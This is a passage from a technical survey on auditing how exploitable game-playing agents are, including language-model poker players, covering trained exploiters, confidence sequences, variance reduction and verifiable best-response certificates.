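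PSRO, one of the specialised algorithms, is relevant to audits because it uses trained exploiters. It repeatedly trains a best response to its current mixture of strategies, adds that response to a pool, and computes a new mixture that nothing in the pool can exploit. In both versions of Dark Hex, PSRO's median exploitability across its 50 settings was 1, the maximum on the scale used. So an agent can be safe against every exploiter trained so far and still lose every game to a true best response.

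The exact figures also showed a problem with common training settings. Policy gradient methods usually include a bonus for acting randomly. The best results came with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. An agent trained with those defaults may therefore be much more exploitable than it needs to be.

These games would also be good for testing exploiters. An auditor could train an exploiter against an agent whose exact exploitability is known and measure how much of it the exploiter misses, before relying on exploiters in a game too large for exact calculation. The 7,000 runs compare agents, so they do not show how much exploiters miss.

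*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows the current limit of exact exploitability measurement. Fan and Farina changed how a policy gradient method estimates the benefit of each action, averaging over the agent's possible later actions instead of relying on the ones it took. In three games of this size, their agents were at least 15% less exploitable than agents trained with the other methods they tested.

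For no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina could report only a result against Slumbot, an established poker program. Their agent won 33 ± 19 mBB per hand over a million hands, which they do not consider decisive. Even a decisive win would not be much evidence of how the agent would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

### Estimates from a fixed training budget

Holeček and Lisý used exact calculations for three games and trained exploiters for two larger ones, 13-card Goofspiel and 5×5 Battleship. Their system, NashDreamer, learns a model of the game and lets agents practise inside it, so they need fewer real games. It can use different learning algorithms, and they tested it with two, MMD and RNaD.

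To estimate an agent's equilibrium gap, Holeček and Lisý froze its strategy and trained ten exploiters for each seat. Each exploiter trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 64 games, then played 100,000 games to measure its winnings. If every batch contained only new games, the 20 exploiters played about 3.8 million training games and 2 million test games for each agent. Each exploiter trained for a tenth as long as the agent did, because Holeček and Lisý argue that learning to beat a fixed opponent is easier than learning to play an equilibrium.

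They also used a simple test for failed searches. Each agent has learned to play both seats, so its own strategy for the other seat can serve as an opponent without extra training. A best response must win at least as much against the agent as this strategy does. If an exploiter wins less, its search has failed, and its result doesn't show how exploitable the agent is.

The table shows the estimated gaps for the fully trained agents, calculated from either the best exploiter in each seat or the average of all ten. Replay means the agent also learned from stored earlier games.

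| Agent | Goofspiel, best of ten | Goofspiel, average | Battleship, best of ten | Battleship, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| RNaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| RNaD with replay | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| NashDreamer with RNaD | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

No entry failed the test when it used the best of ten exploiters, and only NashDreamer with RNaD in Goofspiel failed when it used their average. Holeček and Lisý trained ten copies of every agent, and for two copies of this one, the exploiters did worse on average than the partner strategy.

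The estimates are least reliable for the agents that look safest. The failure occurred for the agent with the smallest estimated gap, and the exploiters' results also varied most for this agent, relative to the size of the estimate. The average result from ten exploiters was 45% below the best, compared with 7% for plain MMD in the same game. When ten attempts differ this much, an eleventh could well find a larger gap.

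Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because an exploiter can beat the partner strategy and still be far from a best response. Holeček and Lisý therefore compare the figures only with others obtained on the same budget. Even that comparison assumes that the exploiters fall short of a best response by about the same amount against each agent. Of two equally exploitable agents, the one whose weaknesses are harder to learn would look less exploitable.

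Taking the highest of ten measured averages also biases the estimated gap slightly upward, because the exploiter with the highest average was probably lucky. If payoffs are between −1 and 1, this adds at most about 0.01 here, which is small even compared with the lowest estimate. With fewer test games the bias could matter, and the auditor should then measure the best exploiter again on new games.

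Games between the agents ranked them differently than the estimated gaps did. In Goofspiel, NashDreamer with RNaD won 49.7% of its games against plain RNaD, although its estimated gap was less than half as large. In Battleship, NashDreamer with RNaD beat all four other agents, winning 57% to 68% of its games against each, but had the second-largest estimated gap. NashDreamer with MMD had the smallest estimated gap but won only 38.5% of its games against NashDreamer with RNaD.

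### Language-model players

Most of the recent tests of language models in poker and similar games measure results against chosen opponents. Researchers more often train exploiters against agents that were trained for a single game.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of result for Solly, an agent they trained to play Liar's Poker. Players bid on how often a digit occurs across all hands, and can challenge each other's bids. The table shows Solly's results in a small two-player version, in dollars per 100 hands.

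| Opponent | Hands | Solly's wins | Solly's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 |
| Expert human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

The exploiter is a small neural network that trained for a million steps against a frozen copy of Solly. If the players took each seat equally often, the value of the game is zero, and the last row implies that Solly's exploitability is at least about $12 per 100 hands, or about $7 after allowing for luck at 95% confidence. The other rows give no useful bound. Dewey and colleagues also tried an exploiter with layers four times as large, and it did not win more. Network size was therefore not the limiting factor, but a different training method might do better.

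The language models' exploitability is unknown because they did not play these games against opponents trained to beat them. It may well be high. Both models bid according to fixed probability calculations and generally did not account for bluffing, and GPT-4.1 never used the option to bid again after a challenge. A trained exploiter could probably take advantage of these habits.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play Leduc and limit hold'em against four conventional programs, with 100 games per pairing. In limit hold'em, every model lost on average. In Leduc, average results across the four programs ranged from a loss of 135.5 chips for the smallest model to a gain of 14 for GPT-4.1-mini. All eight lost to the program closest to equilibrium, but two, GPT-4o and o4-mini, lost only 8 chips. These models are now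 well behind the best ones, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The small losses do not show that GPT-4o and o4-mini are hard to exploit, even in Leduc, because a near-equilibrium opponent isn't designed to exploit their mistakes. The GTO Wizard Benchmark has the same limitation, since it measures a model's winnings against one near-equilibrium poker program.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) look at individual decisions instead. They had three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games, including Leduc, and compared many of the models' choices with a near-perfect equilibrium strategy. They also asked each model, separately from its move, what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces.

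When the models had no memory of earlier games, their moves were often unrelated to these stated beliefs. They put between 39% and 53% of their probability on a best response to those beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where the equilibrium strategy varies its action, the model's action never changed with its situation.

These results point to weaknesses but do not measure how much the agent could lose because of them. A strategy can differ from one equilibrium at many points and lose nothing, for example because it follows another equilibrium, while a single bad decision can lose a lot. One of the four test opponents calculates a best response in some of the games, but it is responding to an equilibrium player, so it doesn't adapt to the language model's mistakes.

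An auditor should be able to calculate exploitability exactly in games this small. Leduc has 936 information sets, so an auditor could query a model that keeps no memory between games for its move at each one, then calculate a best response in a fraction of a second. If the model is deterministic, one query per information set is enough. Otherwise, the auditor has to repeat each query to estimate its move probabilities. If the model keeps a memory of earlier games, its strategy changes as it plays, and the auditor would have to treat a series of games as one much larger game.

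Cost is a more serious obstacle in full-sized poker. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites a price of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for a language model playing no-limit hold'em. An exploiter that trained for as many games as those in the NashDreamer tests would play 192,000 hands, at a cost of $13,000 to $58,000. Twenty exploiters would cost at least $250,000.

### Measuring what an exploiter wins

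Once the exploiter is trained, the auditor still has to estimate its average winnings from a limited number of games. Because of luck, a good estimate takes many games. Li and colleagues found that results in Leduc had a standard deviation of about 4 chips per game, so a total over 100 games typically varies by about 40 chips. GPT-4o's loss of 8 chips in 100 games could therefore easily be luck. Playing each deal twice with the seats swapped removes some of this luck.

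An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable if auditors keep playing until the result looks convincing, because each additional look makes a false result more likely. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, auditors who stopped at the first favourable interval found a difference in 61% of cases where there was none.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a range for the true average after every game, and with 95% probability all of these ranges contain the true average. The auditor can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. The agent and the exploiter must both stay fixed during the measurement, so the exploiter has to stop learning first.

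Li and colleagues combine confidence sequences with AIVAT, an existing method for removing luck from poker results. After each random event, such as a deal, AIVAT adds this correction to the result:

correction = (average estimated value over all possible outcomes) − (estimated value of the actual outcome)

Suppose the exploiter is dealt a pair of aces with an estimated value of 3 big blinds, and the average estimate over all hands is 0. AIVAT then subtracts 3 from the exploiter's result for that game. For a poor hand with an estimated value of −0.5, it adds 0.5. These corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they do not change the expected result even if the estimates are wrong, but better estimates remove more of the noise.

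This correction requires the true probability of each outcome, and the auditor must fix the estimates before each game begins, but can use results from earlier games to improve them. The same correction works for a player's own random choices if the auditor knows their probabilities. In an audit, the auditor always has these probabilities for the exploiter, but has them for the agent only if its developer provides them.

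Li and colleagues applied the method to 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em played by 15 language-model agents. AIVAT reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54. They then measured how many hands it took to estimate average winnings to within one big blind, using two kinds of confidence sequence:

- The asymptotic kind adapts to the variance observed so far, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many games. With this kind, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones.
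- The exact kind is valid after any number of games, but requires a limit B on how much one game can win or lose. With this kind, uncorrected results needed only 1.37 times as many hands.

The exact kind benefits so little because its margin after t games cannot be smaller than

4B · ln(2/α) / t

where α is the permitted probability of error. Each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds, so B = 200. With α = 0.05, a margin of one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, even if the corrections remove all the noise.

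Even the factor of 1.37 has no guarantee. A correction can push a result beyond 200 big blinds, and Li and colleagues have no proven limit for corrected results in hold'em. They have one for Leduc, where uncorrected results are at most 13 chips and corrected ones at most 117. With the larger limit, a margin of half a chip takes at least 3,453 hands. By their rule of thumb, uncorrected results would need only about a quarter as many hands for this margin, so an exact guarantee would take more hands with the correction than without it.

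The asymptotic kind is much faster, but its error rate can exceed the intended 5%. In tests on the hold'em data, the error rate for corrected results averaged 12.4%, compared with 2.3% in Leduc. The hold'em rate may be high because the method sometimes stops very early. For a margin of half a big blind, it needed a median of only 57 hands, although its guarantee assumes a large sample.

The precision an auditor needs depends on how much the exploiter wins. A margin of error of one big blind (1,000 mBB) per hand would be enough to confirm the 3,180 mBB per hand that local best response won from leading poker programs, but far too wide to detect a difference of 33 mBB.

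An auditor who tests several exploiters also has to allow for the number of tests. If ten exploiters have no advantage, the chance that at least one of ten independent 95% intervals wrongly shows an advantage could be as high as 40%. Dividing α by ten corrects for this, and with exact intervals it raises the minimum number of hands by only about 60%. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the best exploiter using one set of games and measure its winnings on another.

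No amount of precision turns the result into an upper bound. For an agent x and exploiter y, exploitability consists of two parts:

exploitability of x = (v − u(x, y)) + (u(x, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′))

More games against y give a better estimate of the first part. They don't measure the second part, which is how much more a best response would win than y does.

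## What must an auditor be given before a guarantee is possible?

A guarantee has to cover every opponent, including those nobody has trained. Zhang and Sandholm's certificates can do this, but their methods assume correct payoff bounds, a full view of each game and control of both players. An auditor of a trained agent may have none of these, and the agent may not have a fixed strategy. Most of these problems can be at least partly fixed.

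### Payoff bounds that are tight enough

Correct bounds can still be too loose to help. For example, when an agent tosses a coin to choose its move in each of 20 rounds of repeated matching pennies, a one-sided certificate with ε = 0.05 can leave out the last two rounds, but only if the lower bound at each unexplored leaf counts the rounds the agent has already won.

If the simulator instead reports a range of 0 to 1 at every position, each unexplored leaf counts as a total loss. The agent averages 0.5 against an opponent who also tosses fair coins, and the certified value can be at most 0.05 lower. Even if the trunk leaves out only the games in which the agent does worst, it can omit at most 15% of all games. The auditor can avoid this limit by tracking the score during play and using it to narrow the range at each position.

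A one-sided certificate also allows bounds that hold for the audited agent but not for every agent. In no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds, a player can lose 200 big blinds from almost any early position. If the auditor leaves out a part of the game that comes up once in a thousand hands, the pessimistic calculation must allow for an average loss of 200 mBB per hand. A developer could add a rule that the agent folds rather than put in more than 20 big blinds. An agent that folds loses only what it has already put in, so the allowance falls to 20 mBB per hand. An opponent might exploit the rule by betting past the limit, so the auditor has to audit the agent with the rule in place.

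### Seeing the game from one seat

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 method requires the auditor to see the agent's cards and hidden moves, but an auditor playing as the opponent may never see them. If the agent's strategy is fixed, the auditor can instead build a tree in which each node is a record of what the opponent has seen and done so far.

After any such record and any move by the opponent, chance and the agent together determine the probability of each thing the opponent might see next. These probabilities don't depend on how the opponent chooses its moves. The opponent therefore faces a one-player game with chance moves and no hidden information, where its best response earns exactly as much as in the original game. The auditor can estimate the probabilities by sampling and certify the agent with high probability, as long as the result of each game is visible.

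The new tree can be much smaller than the old one. If the opponent in 20-round pennies sees nothing until the end, only its own moves matter, and these can form about a million sequences. Playing about 3,500 games per sequence, or 3.7 billion in total, is enough to estimate every average result to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A trunk built from full histories would need 69 billion leaves to certify a coin-tossing agent in this seat. But if the opponent sees every move the agent makes, the new tree is as large as the old one.

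A learned model of the game is a less reliable substitute for missing information. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) trains a system called LAMIR to predict legal moves, rewards and what each player will see next. LAMIR needs complete records of both players during training, but during play it needs only what its own player can see. It then searches ahead in the learned model, grouping similar information sets to keep the search manageable. In Goofspiel with 15 cards, it won 80% of its games against agents trained without search.

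The learned model can be wrong. In five-card Goofspiel, LAMIR had enough capacity to represent every information set separately, but its strategy was still exploitable, mainly because of errors in the predicted rewards. So an upper bound calculated in a learned model is not an upper bound in the real game. An auditor could still use the model to look for exploiters, since any exploiter that also wins in the real game gives a lower bound on exploitability. LAMIR is not designed for games with chance moves, which rules out poker for now.

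### The agent's action probabilities

An auditor who can only observe the agent's moves must allow for sampling error at each one, as at any chance node. If the auditor can read the agent's probabilities for its moves, Zhang and Sandholm's method doesn't need to sample those moves.

In 20-round pennies, an agent that never sees the opponent's moves has about a million information sets, and an auditor can read all its probabilities with one query for each. By the 2021 formula, an auditor who only observes the moves needs about 2,900 visits to an information set to reduce the margin there to 10% of the remaining payoff range. Half of the information sets are in the last round, and an agent that tosses fair coins reaches each of those once in 524,288 games on average. At that rate, 2,900 visits take about 1.5 billion games, even if the auditor pools all the positions that the agent cannot tell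 apart.

The auditor must be given the probabilities the agent actually uses. The software around a neural network may remove unlikely moves or substitute a default when something goes wrong, so a certificate based on the network's output alone would describe a different agent. The auditor should query the complete system, or at least test whether its recorded moves match the stated probabilities.

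An auditor may also use the probabilities to remove luck from measured results. Li and colleagues show that these corrections remain unbiased only if the auditor uses the probabilities in force just before each move and decides whether to apply a correction before the move is made. They also propose publishing the corrected results up to the point where the evaluation stopped, along with the stopping rule, confidence level and payoff bound, so that anyone can recalculate the reported interval.

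### More than two players

Exploitability compares an agent with the value of a two-player zero-sum game, and games with more players generally have no such value. Zhang and Sandholm's certificates still apply to those games, but they show only that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The 2021 version extends this to coarse correlated equilibria. In these, players coordinate through a shared random signal, and none would gain by ignoring it from the start. Neither kind of certificate limits how much an agent can lose when its opponents deviate together.

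For example, suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who is alone in their choice pays 1 to each of the others. If everyone always plays heads, nobody can gain by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the agent keeps playing heads and the other two switch to tails, the agent loses 2 every game. An agent that tosses a fair coin does better, though it still loses 1 a game on average to two opponents who always play heads.

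An auditor can still establish a minimum payoff by treating all the opponents as one player who sees everything that any of them sees and wants only to make the agent lose. A one-sided certificate then gives a payoff that the agent will get at least, on average, against any group of opponents. In the coin game, the highest minimum that any agent can guarantee is −1, and the coin-tossing agent achieves it.

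This minimum also holds when the opponents have their own interests, but it may be very pessimistic. Real opponents may be unable to share what they know, or may have to hurt themselves to hurt the agent. The same applies to two-player games that are not zero-sum.

### A strategy that stays fixed

Exploitability is defined for a single strategy, and an agent that remembers earlier games may not have one. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a variant of matching pennies. The opponent puts down a coin, a random public event comes out red or blue, and then the agent puts down its coin. The agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. It plays perfectly if its probabilities of heads after red and after blue average 1/2.

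The example agent, PlayCache, plays heads for whichever colour comes up first and tails for the other, and it keeps to those choices in later games. An auditor who asks for its move after each colour gets heads for one and tails for the other, which is a perfect strategy. But an opponent who plays heads in the first game is certain to win it. No fixed strategy describes this agent, because its choice for each colour depends on which colour came up first.

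Search during play can cause a similar problem even in an agent without memory. An agent that runs a new search at every position may find part of a different equilibrium each time. Suppose that after red it follows an equilibrium that always plays heads there, and after blue it follows one that plays heads half the time. Each equilibrium is safe, but the combination plays heads 75% of the time, and an opponent who always plays heads wins 0.5 per game from it.

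Šustr and colleagues tested this with Online Outcome Sampling, a search method. Each search produced a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001, but the strategy the agent actually followed had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million iterations per search. They chose the starting conditions to make the searches disagree, so 0.17 may not be typical. An auditor of such an agent must run a separate search at every information set and calculate the exploitability of the combined strategy, rather than only check the output of a single search.

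The simplest fix is to freeze the agent's weights and clear its memory after every game. Any later update to the weights creates a new agent, which needs its own certificate. If the agent must keep its memory between games, the auditor has to treat the whole series as one much longer game. Ten games of ordinary matching pennies have about a million possible outcomes.

Some agents with memory have guarantees because of how they work. According to Šustr and colleagues, the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus always play in line with one particular near-equilibrium, even though they search during play, so the exploitability of that near-equilibrium still applies. PlayCache satisfies a weaker condition, which is that after any series of games, some equilibrium matches everything it has done. An agent of this kind, if the equilibria it matches have an exploitability of at most ε, earns on average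 at least

v − ε − SΔ/k

over k games, where S is the number of its information sets and Δ the range of payoffs. In Leduc poker, with 468 information sets for each player and a range of 26 chips, the last term falls below 0.05 chips only after about 243,000 games. That is little comfort for someone who plays a few hundred.

Agents that keep learning can have a guarantee based on regret. An equilibrium strategy earns at least v on average against any opponent. So if an agent's total payoff over k games is at most R below what the best fixed strategy would have earned in the same games, its average payoff per game is at least v − R/k. The auditor then has to verify the learning rule instead of a strategy.

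### What full rules make possible

With the full rules of a small game, an agent can adapt to its opponent and still have an upper bound on its exploitability at every moment. Li and Huang show this in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* with a method called CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses). It tries to win more than an equilibrium strategy would from a weak opponent, within a fixed exploitability budget:

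1. Start with a near-equilibrium strategy and count the opponent's actions in different kinds of situation.
2. At set points during the match, find the frequencies that differ from equilibrium by more than chance can explain, and build a cautious model of the opponent from them.
3. Compute a candidate strategy against an opponent who follows the model with weight p at each decision and otherwise plays freely.
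4. Calculate what a best response over the full tree would win against the complete candidate.
5. Play the candidate only if its exploitability is within the budget. Otherwise, try a smaller p. Make no changes to the accepted strategy until the next set point.

The guarantee comes entirely from steps 4 and 5. If the model of the opponent is wrong, the agent may win less than it could have, but its exploitability is still within the budget.

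Li and Huang compared CS-RNR with Fixed-Mix, which uses the same model of the opponent but plays a best response to it in half the hands and the near-equilibrium strategy in the rest. The last two columns of the table give the highest exploitability of any strategy each method played, in chips per hand for Leduc and points per game for Liar's Dice.

| Game | Information sets | Budget | CS-RNR | Fixed-Mix |
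|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 3 ranks | 288 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 2.04 |
| Liar's Dice, one three-sided die each | 192 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| Leduc, 5 ranks | 780 | 0.15 | 0.088 | 1.52 |

In three-rank Leduc, Fixed-Mix had an exploitability of 2.04, which is 13.6 times the budget. A best response to a model can be extremely exploitable, and playing it only half the time may not reduce the exploitability enough. Here, the best response must have had an exploitability of at least 4.08. CS-RNR avoids this problem because its candidate must also do well against an opponent who departs from the model at any decision.

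Playing safely reduced winnings only slightly here. Against 24 test opponents in three-rank Leduc, CS-RNR ended up winning 0.209 chips per hand more than the equilibrium strategy would, compared with 0.227 for Fixed-Mix. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy from the start could have won 1.169, so both methods missed most of the possible gain.

Li and Huang then audited 36,000 hands against opponents that adapted to the agent. The first recalculated its best response whenever the agent changed strategy. The second played weakly on purpose, then switched to a best response. The third played an equilibrium for 400 hands before deviating. Each opponent played five matches of 800 hands in each of the three games. The agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than 0.005, the allowance for numerical error. Without a budget, the same system lost 1.79 chips per hand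 to the first opponent in three-rank Leduc.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence than the number of hands suggests. Li and Huang calculated the expected loss exactly for each hand, and by definition no opponent can win more than a best response, so the audit mainly tests the software. It would not reveal an error in the rules the software uses, because the same rules determine both the limit and the expected loss.

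The method can also be slow to detect a weakness. In five-rank Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but only in a situation that rarely came up. CS-RNR did not encounter it often enough in 800 hands and won nothing extra from these opponents.

An auditor could likewise ask any developer who can calculate best responses to certify each complete strategy before using it and not change it afterwards. Li and Huang leave it to future work to find approximate best-response calculations that would still give valid upper bounds in full-sized poker.

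### A certificate made of values

A developer who has calculated a best response could also hand over the intermediate results, so that an auditor can check them without repeating the whole calculation. The auditor needs a number W(I) for each of the opponent's information sets I, where an information set is everything the opponent has seen and done before a decision. W(I) should be an upper bound on the opponent's expected payoff from there, however the opponent continues.

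The auditor checks one inequality for each action a at each decision point:

W(I) ≥ (sum over J of P(J | I, a) · W(J)) + P(end | I, a) · r(I, a)

Here J runs over the opponent's possible next decision points, and P(J | I, a) is the probability that play reaches J next. P(end | I, a) is the probability that the game ends first, and r(I, a) is the opponent's average payoff if it does. These probabilities depend on chance, on the agent's strategy, and on what the agent is likely to be holding given its earlier moves. A similar inequality at the start of the game gives a number W₀ for the whole game.

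If all the inequalities hold, W₀ is a valid upper bound on what any opponent can win. The proof works backwards from the end of the game:

1. At a decision point with no further decisions after it, the inequality states directly that no action earns more than W(I).
2. At an earlier decision point, suppose the numbers at all the following ones are valid. The right-hand side is then at least what the opponent can earn by choosing a, so W(I) is valid too.
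3. An opponent who randomises earns an average of what the individual actions earn, so randomising cannot beat the bound.
4. Repeating step 2 back to the start shows that no opponent can win more than W₀.

The agent therefore earns at least −W₀ on average, and its exploitability is at most v + W₀.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) use this kind of inequality for Markov decision processes in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They proved their certificates sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a verified checker. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually hit the 15-minute limit for models with more than 10 million.

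Some certificates for processes with loops need extra conditions because the process might never end. A finite game has no loops, so the inequalities are enough. Rounding can still produce invalid certificates. A standard algorithm using ordinary computer arithmetic produced many, which the checker detected by using exact fractions.

Values can also express the short induction proof for repeated pennies, which a trunk cannot. If a coin-tossing agent has won m rounds and k are still to play, the formula

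W = −(m + k/2) / T

satisfies every inequality, with both sides equal. At the start W₀ = −1/2, and since v = 1/2, the agent's exploitability is zero. As with the induction proof, the auditor still has to establish that the coins are fair after every possible history.

### Why spot checks are not enough

Checking a random selection of the inequalities can miss a violation. In the earlier example, the agent wins after every sequence of 20 binary moves by the opponent except one secret sequence. Suppose a win for the opponent is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the developer sets W = 0 everywhere. The opponent has 1,048,575 decision points, and the inequality fails only at the last one before the secret sequence is complete. An auditor who checks 10,000 decision points at random has a 99% chance of missing it.

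More generally, let d(I) be the largest amount by which any inequality fails at I. Substituting the inequalities into one another from the start of the game shows that no opponent y can win more than

W₀ + sum over I of (probability that y reaches I) · d(I)

A failure therefore does little harm if it depends on a rare deal of the cards. If d(I) = 1 and chance allows play to reach I only once in 10,000 games, the failure adds at most 0.0001 to the bound. But if the opponent's own moves lead to I, the failure can add the full 1. A random sample with no failures limits the proportion of decision points that have them, but this is of little use when an opponent can steer play to those points.

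Ignoring small failures is also dangerous. Suppose the developer's numbers along the secret sequence rise in steps of 0.05, from 0 at the first move to 0.95 at the last. Each inequality along the sequence then fails by only 0.05. A checker that tolerated errors of this size would accept every one of these inequalities, and would therefore accept the false claim that the opponent can never win.

Checking only some decision points can still help find flaws. An auditor who trains an exploiter can test the inequalities at every decision point the exploiter visits, and may find an error before the exploiter has learned to win. If all of those points pass, the auditor has evidence about them but no upper bound on the agent's exploitability.

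### Symmetry, abstraction and faster calculation

Some games contain many equivalent positions. Four-card Omaha poker has 270,725 possible starting hands, but only 16,432 if hands that differ only by swapping suits count as the same. A best-response calculation can treat equivalent hands as one without losing accuracy, provided that the agent plays them the same way. A neural network may play a hand of hearts differently from the matching hand of spades, unless the developer relabels the suits into a standard order before passing the cards to the network. Without this step, the audit could miss a weakness that appears in only one suit.

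Abstraction goes further and merges positions that are merely similar. Suppose the auditor can prove that, for every pair of strategies, the agent's expected payoff in the simplified game is within e of its payoff in the real one. Then the agent's worst-case payoff also differs by at most e between the two games. If the auditor takes v from the simplified game as well, the error in exploitability is at most 2e.

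Proving a useful value of e is the hard part. Zhang and Sandholm note that the existing guarantees for general games do not scale to no-limit hold'em and require knowing how the simplified game differs from the real one. If the simplification only removes some of the opponent's options, such as unusual bet sizes, a best response in the simplified game still gives a lower bound on exploitability when v is known. It gives no upper bound, because the opponent might beat the agent with one of the missing bets.

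In practice, researchers often measure the loss afterwards. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had a language model propose features for grouping poker hands, solved the simplified game, and then calculated exactly how exploitable the resulting strategies were. They tested this on two endgames with one card still to come. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of the pot, averaged over the two players.

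| Groups of hands | First endgame | Second endgame |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.37% | 13.59% |
| 50 | 1.42% | 4.83% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 1.02% |

Using more groups produced much less exploitable strategies, but nobody could have predicted these figures from the groupings, because the exact calculation required the full endgame. Abstraction reduced the computation needed to find the strategies but not the computation needed to audit them. The figures do not cover earlier betting rounds.

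Faster best-response calculations, such as those Johanson and colleagues used for limit hold'em, avoid these approximations and cover every opponent. They still require the full rules and the agent's probabilities at all its information sets. An agent that searches for one second per move would take more than 11 days to answer a million queries, unless it ran on several machines.

### Guarantees against some opponents

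An auditor who cannot cover every opponent may still be able to cover a useful class of them. In the game with 20 binary moves, only 211 sequences differ from a given sequence in at most two places. If the agent always responds the same way to the same moves, an auditor with a list of 1,000 known lines of attack can test all such variations in at most 211,000 games. These tests can give a guarantee against any opponent who stays within two moves of a known line, but they would miss a secret sequence that differs from every known line in at least three places.

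Another option is to limit how often the agent meets a dangerous opponent. Suppose it earns a on average against ordinary opponents and can never earn less than L in a game. If at most a fraction q of its games are against adversaries, its overall average is at least

(1 − q) · a + q · L

For instance, an agent that wins 60% of its ordinary games and meets an adversary in at most 1% of its games wins at least 59.4% overall. The auditor can estimate a, the win rate in ordinary games, from a few thousand games and needs no trunk. But the guarantee also depends on q, how often the agent meets an adversary. That depends on where the agent plays and can change without any change to the agent. For example, an adversary who finds a winning line may come back and play it every day.

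Limits on the opponent's computing power are harder to use. An opponent that can try only a million sequences is unlikely to find a random secret sequence of 40 moves by trial and error. But an opponent with the sequence built in also falls within the limit, because it needs almost no computation to win. The auditor would have to assume something about how opponents find their strategies, such as that they cannot read the agent's weights or learn from someone who already knows the flaw.
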